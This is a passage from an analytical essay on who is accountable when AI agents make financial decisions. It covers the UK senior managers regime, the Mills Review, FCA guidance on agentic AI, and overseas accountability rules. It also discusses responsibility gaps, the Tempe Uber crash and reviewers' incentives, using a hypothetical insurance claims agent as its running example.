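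Senior-manager accountability rules do not require a human reviewer. A senior manager must control their area effectively, and may argue that automatic limits and sampling do this better for small payments than an officer would. Appointing a reviewer is also not enough to show that the manager took reasonable steps. The extra conduct rule on delegation covers both the reviewer's suitability and the manager's oversight of the work, and even a suitable reviewer is not a control if they have only 12 seconds per case.

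So the manager has to supply what the officer lacks, including the authority to halt a refusal without a superior's consent, a working button and enough colleagues to keep the time per case near six minutes. If the insurer adds 160 large payments to the officer's 80 refusals, the time per case falls to two minutes. Somebody has to report that change to the chief operations officer, who can then hire more staff, reduce the number of reviewed steps or accept the risk in writing.

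Officers must also be able to report faults upwards quickly. Suppose an officer notices that the agent misreads plumbers' reports and wrongly refuses about four leak claims a day. The officer can halt the refusals they see, but colleagues who haven't noticed the pattern will approve the ones they review. If the officer can only reach the senior manager through a monthly committee, the agent may propose 80 wrong refusals over 20 working days before anyone with power over it hears of the fault. If the officer can call a duty manager who may suspend refusals of leak claims the same day, the agent proposes about four. The senior manager need not suspend the refusals personally, but must have given somebody the power to do so.

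### No separate senior manager for AI

In October 2022, the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA published a discussion paper that raised the idea of making one senior manager responsible for AI. Most respondents thought this would not improve governance, and the regulators' feedback statement a year later did not propose such a role.

One argument for a dedicated role is that other senior managers may not understand the technology. A chief operations officer who has spent a career in call centres may not know what to ask about a language model. A dedicated role would also give the regulators one person to question about a model that the firm uses in six departments. But an insurer may use AI in pricing, fraud detection, claims and complaints, and an AI manager could not run all four. If leak claims go wrong, the fault may lie in the exclusion clause, the agent's reading of it or the officer's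 workload, and the claims manager can deal with all of these. The claims manager would also have an excuse if somebody else answered for "the AI". The regulators' choice looks right for a process like this one, provided the claims manager can get technical advice from somebody other than the supplier.

The choice left open what such a manager has to do. In December 2025, BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*, a law firm's briefing, reported that the FCA had again told Parliament's Treasury Committee that it would rely on existing frameworks, including the SM&CR. In January 2026, the committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* criticised the authorities for waiting to see what would happen. It called on the FCA to publish comprehensive and practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers have to do to answer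 for harm AI causes.

Firms welcomed the FCA's promise not to write special rules for AI, but similarly complained that it was hard to work out how the existing rules apply in new situations, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. In May the FCA reopened an online consultation on good practice. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, advised its clients at the time that they were still subject to supervision despite the lack of an AI rulebook, and that they should be able to show how their governance works in practice.

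### The Mills Review

Sheldon Mills drew on 140 written submissions and published the review in July 2026. Mills arranges uses of AI by what is left for the person to do, in five roles. Applied to the claims agent, they look like this:

| Role | What the person does | With the claims agent | Mills on the senior managers regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Uses AI as a tool | The officer asks for a summary of the plumber's report | Works |
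| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the AI | The officer and the agent work out a settlement between them | Works |
| Consultant | Decides after the AI has compared options and made a recommendation | The agent recommends a refusal and the officer decides | Works, but may need the person to challenge the AI effectively |
| Approver | Authorises what the AI has prepared | The agent writes the refusal and the officer releases it | Becomes more complex |
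| Observer | Monitors results while the AI acts within set limits | The agent refuses claims and the officer reads a sample later | Comes under pressure |

Mills expects few parts of finance to become fully autonomous, and does not predict that every process will move down this list. Firms will probably automate routine steps that are easy to reverse and keep stronger controls on those that matter more to customers. Mills also warns that human oversight is not a simple safeguard.

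The consultant and approver roles are less distinct than the table suggests. In both, the agent proposes a refusal and the officer presses a button. An officer with six minutes for each refusal can read the plumber's report and decide, but an officer with two minutes can mostly just authorise. Lengthening the queue could therefore move an insurer from the part of the list where Mills thinks the regime works to the part where it becomes harder to apply, even if the software and the officer's job title stayed the same.

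The Mills Review expects that firms will find it difficult to produce evidence of meaningful human control when the human's role is that of an observer. It says accountability in that role "remains clear but harder to exercise". Elsewhere it goes further and describes a possible gap in which the regulator cannot identify who was responsible for an outcome. Tamara Raoufi, a lawyer quoted in TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services*, likewise says that it becomes harder to determine who is responsible. These statements are consistent if naming the accountable manager is treated as separate from proving that manager's responsibility for an outcome. An insurer that has properly completed its statements of responsibilities can always name someone, but it is much harder to establish what that person could have done about a change to a supplier's model, or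 whether they should have known about it.

The chief operations officer was already an observer before the insurer bought the agent. The decisions were made by 40 claims handlers, whom the senior manager controlled through training, targets and samples. But each handler was personally subject to the conduct rules, could explain a decision when asked, and mostly made different mistakes from their colleagues. The agent has no legal personality, as Mills notes, citing the Law Commission, so nobody can sue or prosecute it. It can also repeat the same misreading in every leak claim. Once the agent decides and the officer only observes, no person is answerable for an individual refusal, and the senior manager's controls have to make up for that.

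Mills and the respondents agree that the regime should stay, and no respondent asked for a different model of accountability. Most firms have already built their governance around the regime, so their support is not strong evidence for keeping it. Mills also argues that firms racing to adopt AI may treat fines as a cost of growth, and that personal accountability makes this harder because the individual manager has something to lose. The problem may also ease if future models become less opaque, or if better tests before and after launch give managers more to rely on.

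The review's third recommendation is that the FCA clarify how senior managers can demonstrate reasonable steps when decisions are spread over several systems. It also calls for firms to monitor AI both before launch and in operation, and to have controls that detect when a system leaves its expected bounds. Mills does not set out what would be enough. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, interpreted the result as leaving the regime unchanged, with clarification for autonomous AI still to come.

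### The FCA's guidance of autumn 2026

The FCA gave its first answer on 19 October 2026 in *AI in financial services* (2026), which collects examples of good practice and of practice that needs to improve. The examples come from its supervision of firms, its contacts with the industry and its programmes for firms to test AI. LawFuel reports that they cover the FCA's Consumer Duty (the duty to deliver good outcomes for retail customers) and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA also warns against relying too heavily on AI suppliers. Overreliance on a supplier was essentially what had gone wrong at TSB.

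Examples have some advantages over rules. The FCA can add to them as the technology changes, and Mills counted more than 20 new frontier models in the months the review took. Insurers given a detailed list of required controls would also be tempted to do only what it requires. But an example shows how well or badly one firm did in its own circumstances, so the chief operations officer cannot tell from it whether two officers are enough for 80 refusals a day.

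The plainest criticism from lawyers came from David Rundle, a partner at BCLP. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), an article about a gap in senior managers' accountability, he said that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what it expects. Latham & Watkins advised firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples, keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations and prepare for closer scrutiny. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports some lawyers' warning that the FCA may take supervisory and enforcement action over failings it has detected at more than 200 firms.

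These two worries reinforce each other, because vague expectations matter more to a manager who may soon have to defend a decision. The ban on hindsight offers some protection. If the FCA had published nothing about staffing approval gates when the insurer set one up, it would struggle to argue that every competent manager would have chosen four officers instead of two. But it could easily argue that any competent manager would have asked how long a review takes.

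On 24 November the FCA addressed AI agents specifically in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the firm and its senior managers remain responsible whether they built the system or bought it. Firms must also show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls it needs in real time and under stress.

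The third item is the most useful for the claims officer. A real-time control has to act on a refusal before the letter goes out, so a monthly report cannot be the only control. Stress for an insurer might mean a storm that brings 5,000 claims in a day instead of 1,000. If the agent still refuses 8% of them, the two officers have 400 refusals to check, or 40 hours of work. The chief operations officer should decide beforehand whether the refusals will wait, other staff will help, or the agent will pay small claims and leave the refusals for later. Managers can use the expectations to identify which questions to answer, but the expectations set no minimum time per case and no catch rate.

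The FCA also wants firms to prepare for customers who use their own agents to deal with them. Firms should work out how they will recognise such an agent, what its owner has consented to and what it may do. If a customer's agent accepts £485 for damage worth £520, the insurer needs to know whether the customer allowed it to settle. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that the FCA, in separate advice to consumers, describes several ways to grant that authority. For example, the customer can approve each transaction or let the agent act within preset limits. The insurer has the same choice between an approval gate and system limits in its own process. The trade press took customer control as the main message, and O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports that the regulator wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers.

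The FCA plans to continue with its Agentic Policy Sprint, which will bring together firms, technology providers and policymakers. It updated its October examples on 1 December. The Treasury Committee asked for comprehensive guidance by the end of 2026. So far, the FCA has given firms illustrations and questions about what a senior manager must do.

### Australia, Ireland and the United States

Australia's Financial Accountability Regime has applied to banks since March 2024 and to insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. Firms register their accountable persons with the regulators, and these people must take reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of listed financial laws. The main difference from the UK is that the Australian act sets no direct fine for an individual who fails in this duty. Instead, the regulators can disqualify the person, and the firm must hold back part of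 senior executives' bonuses for years and cut them after a breach. An Australian chief operations officer could lose part of a bonus over a badly supervised AI claims agent without a regulator having to win a case against them.

Ireland's Senior Executive Accountability Regime, in force since July 2024 for banks, insurers and some investment firms, is closer to the British model. It has approved role holders, statements of responsibilities and a duty to take reasonable steps to keep the firm from breaking the rules. The same reform let the Central Bank of Ireland act against individuals for their own misconduct. Previously, it had to tie them to a breach by the firm. Neither country's regime creates a separate role for AI.

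The US market access rule is much narrower, but it ties the accountable person more closely to the individual step. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted it in 2010 for brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. Their systems must check each order before it goes out and block any that exceed set credit or capital limits or look erroneous. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks. Each year, the chief executive must certify that the checks comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed them.

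The first case under the rule shows that a chief executive's signature can achieve little. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost over $460 million. Before trading began, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the fault, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not act on them. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls and that its chief executive's certificate was defective because it confirmed that the firm had processes for complying, but not that its controls complied. Knight paid $12 million, and the SEC did not charge the chief executive.

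An insurance version of the rule would require the chief operations officer to certify each year that no refusal can be sent without passing the gate, that the "Hold" button blocks the letter, and that someone has tested both. This would be a sensible addition to the UK regime, where a statement of responsibilities records who is responsible for a control but not whether it works. Knight's certificate suggests that the rule should require a test result rather than a description of a process.

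### Proposals to name people outside finance

Several proposals would make named people accountable for AI more generally. Lord Holmes's Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which he introduced in the House of Lords in 2023 and again in 2025, would require businesses that develop, deploy or use AI to have a designated AI officer, who would have to ensure that the business uses AI safely, ethically and without bias or discrimination. California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to designate senior personnel to ensure that staff follow the company's safety protocol, and to have a senior officer sign an annual statement of compliance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which California passed a year later, requires large developers to describe their internal governance but does not require such a signature.

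Two measures already in force provide for some senior-manager accountability. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers who sign it to allocate responsibility for severe risks at every level of the organisation, including top management, but it does not make those people answerable to a regulator. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 makes senior managers answerable to the regulator, Ofcom, but only for a narrow duty. Ofcom can require an online service to name a senior manager responsible for answering its information requests, and that manager can commit a crime by failing to take all reasonable steps to prevent a breach.

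The argument for extending such rules to AI developers is that they control model behaviour for which other firms are held accountable. Mills observes that firms and individuals in finance remain accountable even where a model's behaviour is partly outside their control. If a developer releases a new version that misreads plumbers' reports, a hundred insurers may refuse valid claims on the same morning. Each insurer's chief operations officer will have to explain the refusals, but the developer's executive who approved the release answers to none of the insurers' regulators. Making that executive accountable by name would give them a personal reason to delay a version that had failed its tests. Employees who found a fault would also know whom to tell, and that person could not later deny having known about it.

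One argument against extending this approach is that the SM&CR depends on things that other sectors lack. The duty of responsibility applies only when the firm has breached a rule, so the rules must be clear enough to establish a breach. The regime also needs a regulator that vets candidates, visits the firm and knows the business well enough to judge what was reasonable. Lord Holmes's AI officer would have a duty to "ensure" safe and ethical use, but that part of the duty has no clear standard and no defence of reasonable steps. In a small company, the job might go to someone who was unable to refuse it. Developers can also argue that they do not decide whether an insurer lets the agent refuse claims without review, and that an executive in California cannot take reasonable steps to manage a claims queue in Leeds.

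There is also little evidence about the SM&CR's effects. When the PRA evaluated the regime in 2020, nearly all the firms it surveyed said it had improved behaviour, but they were describing themselves to their supervisor. Few cases against individuals have reached a public decision, which might mean that managers now take more care or that the regulators find the four elements hard to prove.

The objections are strongest against a general AI officer and weakest where the law already gives a developer specific duties, such as testing a model before release, reporting serious incidents or following its own published safety framework. Where such duties exist, a named executive could answer for the release decision much as a chief operations officer answers for claims, and "reasonable steps" would mean steps to meet those duties. The insurer's manager would remain accountable for the refusals,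 because only the insurer can decide to have a person read them first.

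## Blame, liability and the reviewer's incentives

When the claims agent wrongly refuses a claim, the insurer's records show which officer approved the refusal. Because the officer had the authority to stop it, the customer, the insurer and perhaps a court may want to hold the officer responsible for the harm. That is fair only if the officer had a real chance to prevent it. Even a fair rule for assigning blame can do harm if it leads officers to stop too many steps or too few.

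A person who is responsible for harm may deserve blame, owe an explanation, or be liable, which means being legally required to pay or to accept a punishment. Blame and liability can fall on different parties. In English law, for example, an employer must usually pay for harm that its employees negligently cause at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

### Control and knowledge

According to Faas, Uth and colleagues in *Don't blame me* (2026), moral responsibility typically requires that a person contributed to the outcome and understood the situation well enough. These conditions correspond to Sterz and colleagues' causal power and epistemic access. A reviewer who let something happen counts as having contributed if they could have stopped it.

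An officer who has six minutes to review the £750 payment, a working hold button and a screen that shows invoice 118 twice has both the control and the knowledge that blame requires, and deserves some blame for approving it. An officer whose hold button does nothing lacks control, and one who sees the 3% underpayment only one file at a time lacks knowledge.

Ignorance is an excuse only if the person could not reasonably have found out. An officer who had six minutes and never opened the file can't plead ignorance of its contents, but one who had 12 seconds can. The question then is whether whoever set the time limit is to blame.

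### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People can answer for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it, and learning makes this very difficult or impossible. Society would therefore have to give up such machines or accept harm for which nobody is responsible.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that Matthias described only one of at least four gaps, and that learning machines did not create it. In large companies and bureaucracies, so many people contribute to a result that sometimes none of them deserves the blame. Applied to automated claims, the four gaps look like this:

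| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | The agent misreads a report in a way that nobody could have predicted |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the decision to others | The officer cannot tell a customer why their fraud score was 83 |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | A benefits office uses a similar agent, and only a private contractor knows its rules |
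| Active responsibility | People who know that they should prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do so | The engineers expect the officers to catch wrong refusals, while the officers assume that the engineers have tested for them |

Naming an officer can help with the last gap, because the officer then knows that preventing wrong refusals is their job. It can help with explanations if the officer understands the decision. But it cannot close a genuine culpability gap. If nobody could have predicted the misreading or seen it in the file, blaming the officer only makes it look as though someone was at fault.

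Some philosophers doubt that culpability gaps matter much. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that society accepts that a bridge may collapse without anyone being to blame, as long as the builders took all reasonable precautions and kept the risk as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that the comparison assumes an agreed standard of reasonable care, which engineers have for bridges but lawyers are still debating whether AI can have. They also think that the gaps give people who can expect to escape blame less reason to prevent harm, make victims less likely to receive compensation, and may lead the public to look for a scapegoat.

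### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, people often blame the operator nearest to it, even if that person had only limited control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Early headlines blamed human error, although managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started the accident.

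Air France flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring the autopilot had to fly the plane themselves. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. News reports concentrated on the pilots and mentioned only later that Airbus had already begun replacing the sensors.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and does not claim that such operators were faultless. Operators don't always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the manufacturer was the main target of blame. The machine had wrongly indicated to its operators that it had delivered no dose, and months of inquiry had implicated the software by the time the press reported the accidents.

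AI now raises similar worries. In an example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a chatbot recommends a medicine the patient should not take, and people blame the nurse, whose job has become checking the chatbot. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), human supervisors can face liability claims even though AI agents may make hundreds of decisions across a network, too many for anyone to review individually.

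### The case for naming a person

Responsibility may disappear altogether if organisations name no individual, as critics of moral crumple zones sometimes conclude they should. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that bureaucracies must attribute responsibility for all their results to humans. These people need something to lose, but they also need room for discretion, which people in a moral crumple zone lack.

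On this view, a person who must answer for a decision has a reason to demand what they need to make it well. A claims officer who expects questions about every approved refusal will complain about a broken hold button. Naming the reviewer also makes harm easier to trace. If one officer approved 40 of the month's 50 wrong refusals, that officer may be careless or overloaded. If the errors are spread evenly over ten officers, the fault probably lies with the agent or the screen.

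The argument about demanding better means applies only to people who can refuse without risking their jobs. A medicines company cannot sell a batch without a Qualified Person's certificate, so it has a strong reason to meet that person's demands. But a claims officer who refuses to approve cases in 12 seconds may lose the job to someone who will.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel. She had an interrupt, in the sense used for the claims agent, because she could take control at any moment by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a knob.

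The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Has a clear line of sight but is still looking down |
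| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve | Could now see Herzberg by scanning the road normally |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second, without an alert | Still looks down |
| About 1 | Continues to hold back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Has not yet taken control |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. The driver, Vasquez, received no warning until it was too late. But the NTSB found that the streetlights were bright enough and an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Vasquez had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The investigators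 concluded that her phone had distracted her. Her lawyers said she had been looking at work messages on another phone.

Uber had made a lapse of this kind more likely and more dangerous. About five months before the crash, it cut the crew from two people to one. Its software also switched off Volvo's emergency braking. When Volvo simulated the crash with ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. Uber filmed its drivers but seldom reviewed the recordings, even though the reviews it did had found 18 drivers breaking its phone rules.

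The NTSB, which does not assign blame or liability, named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It noted that people are very poor at monitoring an automated system for rare failures. Its chairman called the collision "the last link of a long chain" of actions and decisions by Uber, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019).

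Only the driver, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. In a letter that gave no reasons, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She also asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Meyer (2019) reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, while the prosecutor said Vasquez's only job was to watch the road.

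The Tempe crash only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. The driver could not influence how the software classified Herzberg, but she could control where she looked, and watching the road would probably have prevented the death. She therefore met the two conditions for responsibility to a considerable degree. The idea does fit how responsibility was divided, because only the driver was criminally convicted even though the company controlled the number of drivers, the emergency braking and the checks on attention.

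The case also gives little support to the hope that making a named person responsible leads an organisation to provide what that person needs. Uber made one driver responsible for the safety of each car and removed the second person who had worked alongside them. Before it resumed testing in December 2018, it restored the second person and installed cameras that sent an alert when a driver looked away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking active. By then Arizona had suspended its tests, and the company had commissioned an outside review. The driver was convicted more than four years later, so her conviction cannot explain the changes. Investigators traced the harm using the car's recordings, which also contradicted the driver's statement that she had been using the car's tablet.

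### Drone overseers with fewer choices

If liability is meant to make reviewers careful, it matters whether they feel responsible. Faas and colleagues tested how decision support affects this feeling. They analysed answers from 274 people who each watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone. In each video the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group.

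The right action was available in each of the first nine rounds, but every action in the tenth led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

People with only one available action felt less responsible than each of the other groups. They also saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, and felt they had known less about it. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. The one-action group also made faster and better decisions, while going from six actions to two did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants rarely rejected every action. The one-action group did so in 22 of its 700 decisions, and each of the other groups in 11 or fewer. The groups rated the developer's responsibility similarly. According to the paper's abstract, ratings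 of the AI did not change either, but the results show a difference between the one-action and six-action groups.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against pseudo-choices, which cannot change the outcome, and the tenth round of their study suggests why. Nobody could save the drone in that round, yet people who had several useless actions to choose from felt more responsible than those who had one. An insurer could perhaps make officers feel guilty about wrong payments by adding buttons that have no effect.

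The experiment does not prove this. People in the one-action group had made fewer mistakes in the earlier rounds, and the others may have been thinking of crashes they had caused. The participants were also not trained overseers, and no real drone could crash. How responsible people feel may not match how responsible they are, so an officer's guilt is poor evidence of what the officer could have done.

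### What a miss and a false stop cost the reviewer

Suppose a bad payment causes a loss of 50 if it goes through, and a needless stop causes a loss of 10. If *p* is the chance that the payment is bad, letting it through loses 50*p* on average and stopping it loses 10(1 − *p*). The officer should therefore stop it when

50*p* > 10(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/6, or about 17%

But the officer's own losses may be different. If the officer personally loses *s* for a needless stop and *m* for a miss, it is in the officer's interest to stop a payment when *p* is above *s*/(*s* + *m*). An officer who loses 4 for a needless stop and 1 for a miss will stop a payment only if it is more than 80% likely to be bad. An officer who loses 1 for a needless stop and 20 for a miss will stop one that is more than about 5% likely to be bad.

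To see how this affects the insurer and its customers, suppose an officer can sort 100 payments into four groups. Fifty payments each have a 2% chance of being bad, 30 have 10%, ten have 40% and ten have 90%. On average, 17 of the 100 are bad.

| When the officer stops a payment | Payments stopped | Misses | Needless stops | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 17 | 0 | 850 |
| Above 80% | 10 | 8 | 1 | 410 |
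| Above 1/6 | 20 | 4 | 7 | 270 |
| Above 5% | 50 | 1 | 34 | 390 |
| Always | 100 | 0 | 83 | 830 |

All these officers could be equally good at judging payments, because the penalties change only their criterion, not their sensitivity. Many real officers also care about the customer as well as themselves. But fear of supervisors was one reason Poland's employment advisers so rarely changed a profile, so personal losses clearly matter to some reviewers.

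How easily others notice the mistakes also matters. Somebody usually discovers a needless stop within a day or so, when they check the payment and release it. A miss may never be discovered, especially if the customer received too much. Suppose the insurer sets penalties in proportion to the real losses, at 10 for a needless stop and 50 for a miss, but discovers only one miss in ten. The officer then expects to lose only 5 for a miss, and the threshold for stopping a payment rises from 17% to 67%. The insurer could restore the threshold by raising the penalty to 500 for each miss it discovers, but that would be very harsh on the unlucky few. Finding more of the misses, through samples and planted errors, is fairer and also shows what is wrong with the agent.

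### Rules that change the threshold

Under a rule that protects good-faith stops, an officer who halts a payment for an honest reason would not lose pay, face discipline or have to compensate anyone if the payment turns out to be correct. Stop-work authority on oil platforms includes a similar promise. This corrects the 80% threshold, but it can lead officers to stop too many payments. If they face even a small penalty for a miss and none for a needless stop, their safest choice is to stop every payment, which the table shows is hardly better than stopping none. The insurer should therefore protect honest misses too. "Good faith" should also require a reason connected with the case, so that it does not cover an officer who holds a whole queue to avoid blame.

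Productivity targets do more damage than the 80% threshold suggests, because they penalise correct stops as well as needless ones. An officer who loses 4 for any stop and 1 for a miss will let through even a payment they know is wrong. The insurer could avoid this by counting a completed review as finished work, whether the officer releases or holds the payment.

Personal fines lower the threshold, but only as far as officers expect someone to discover their misses. The driver in Tempe risked dismissal for using a phone and prosecution for a crash. These threats did not keep her attention on the road, possibly because Uber rarely looked at the recordings. Fines also can't help officers see a fault that the file does not show, and they give officers a reason to hide their mistakes. Fines make most sense for conduct that officers fully control, such as approving refusals unread when they had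 time to read them.

Employer liability puts the loss on the party best able to prevent it. An officer can respond to a penalty only by working harder or by stopping more or fewer payments, whereas the insurer can also hire staff, improve the screen or replace the agent. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues for strict liability, under which a firm pays whether or not it was at fault, so that it cannot avoid liability by citing an agent's autonomous reasoning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that changes to liability law alone may neglect people's moral responsibility. A firm that has paid the victim may still have nobody who can explain what happened or who feels obliged to prevent a recurrence.

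Employer liability also fails if the employer profits from the error. Suppose the insurer wrongly refuses claims of £4,000 each, and one in five customers complains and is paid. The insurer still keeps an average of £3,200 per claim, before the cost of handling complaints. It has a proper incentive only if it must also find and pay the customers who did not complain. And if it can recover what it pays by docking officers' bonuses, the officers bear the liability.

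Recorded reasons protect officers from being judged in hindsight. An officer who lets through ten payments, each with a 10% chance of being bad, decides correctly every time by the 1/6 standard, yet on average one payment will be bad. Anyone who judges the officer by that payment alone will punish a correct decision. The software's record of the screen and the officer's reasons allows a fairer judgement, and should also show how long the officer had to decide. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* calls for the surrounding software to make such records as events happen, and rejects an agent's later account of itself as evidence. But if officers must write a reason only when they stop a payment, the paperwork further discourages them from stopping one.

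### Matching liability to authority

The conditions of control and knowledge, together with the incentives, sort the possible arrangements for the claims agent:

| What the person or firm controls | What they answer for | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|
| An officer can halt payments alone, sees the evidence and has time to read it | Careless or dishonest decisions, judged by the record | Yes |
| The same officer | Every bad payment that gets through | No, because some misses are unavoidable and the officer will stop too much |
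| An officer needs a superior's consent to halt a payment | Payments that the superior refused to halt | No, the superior had the control |
| An officer has 12 seconds for each case | Errors that take six minutes to find | No, whoever set the workload had the control |
| An officer sees only single files | A 3% underpayment in every file | No, the officer could not have known |
| A senior manager controls staffing and can suspend the agent | Failure to take reasonable steps | Yes |
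| The insurer chooses the agent and receives the savings | Compensation for customers, whoever was at fault | Yes, because compensation does not require blame |

An insurer can also coherently give officers authority without personal liability for honest mistakes, provided that it pays for the resulting harm and someone checks the officers' work. By the reasoning in *A Moral Agency Framework*, the officers would then have too little to lose. But they can still lose their jobs for approving refusals without reading them, and an officer who expects no punishment for an honest mistake is more likely to report it while the insurer can still correct the payment.

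Responsibility can also shift to someone who is told about a problem and can act on it. Suppose an officer tells their manager, the chief operations officer, in writing that the queue leaves 12 seconds to read each refusal. The officer has done what they could, and the manager now knows about the shortage and can address it. If the manager leaves the queue as it is, the manager is responsible for the wrong refusals that nobody had time to read, even though each record still carries the officer's name.
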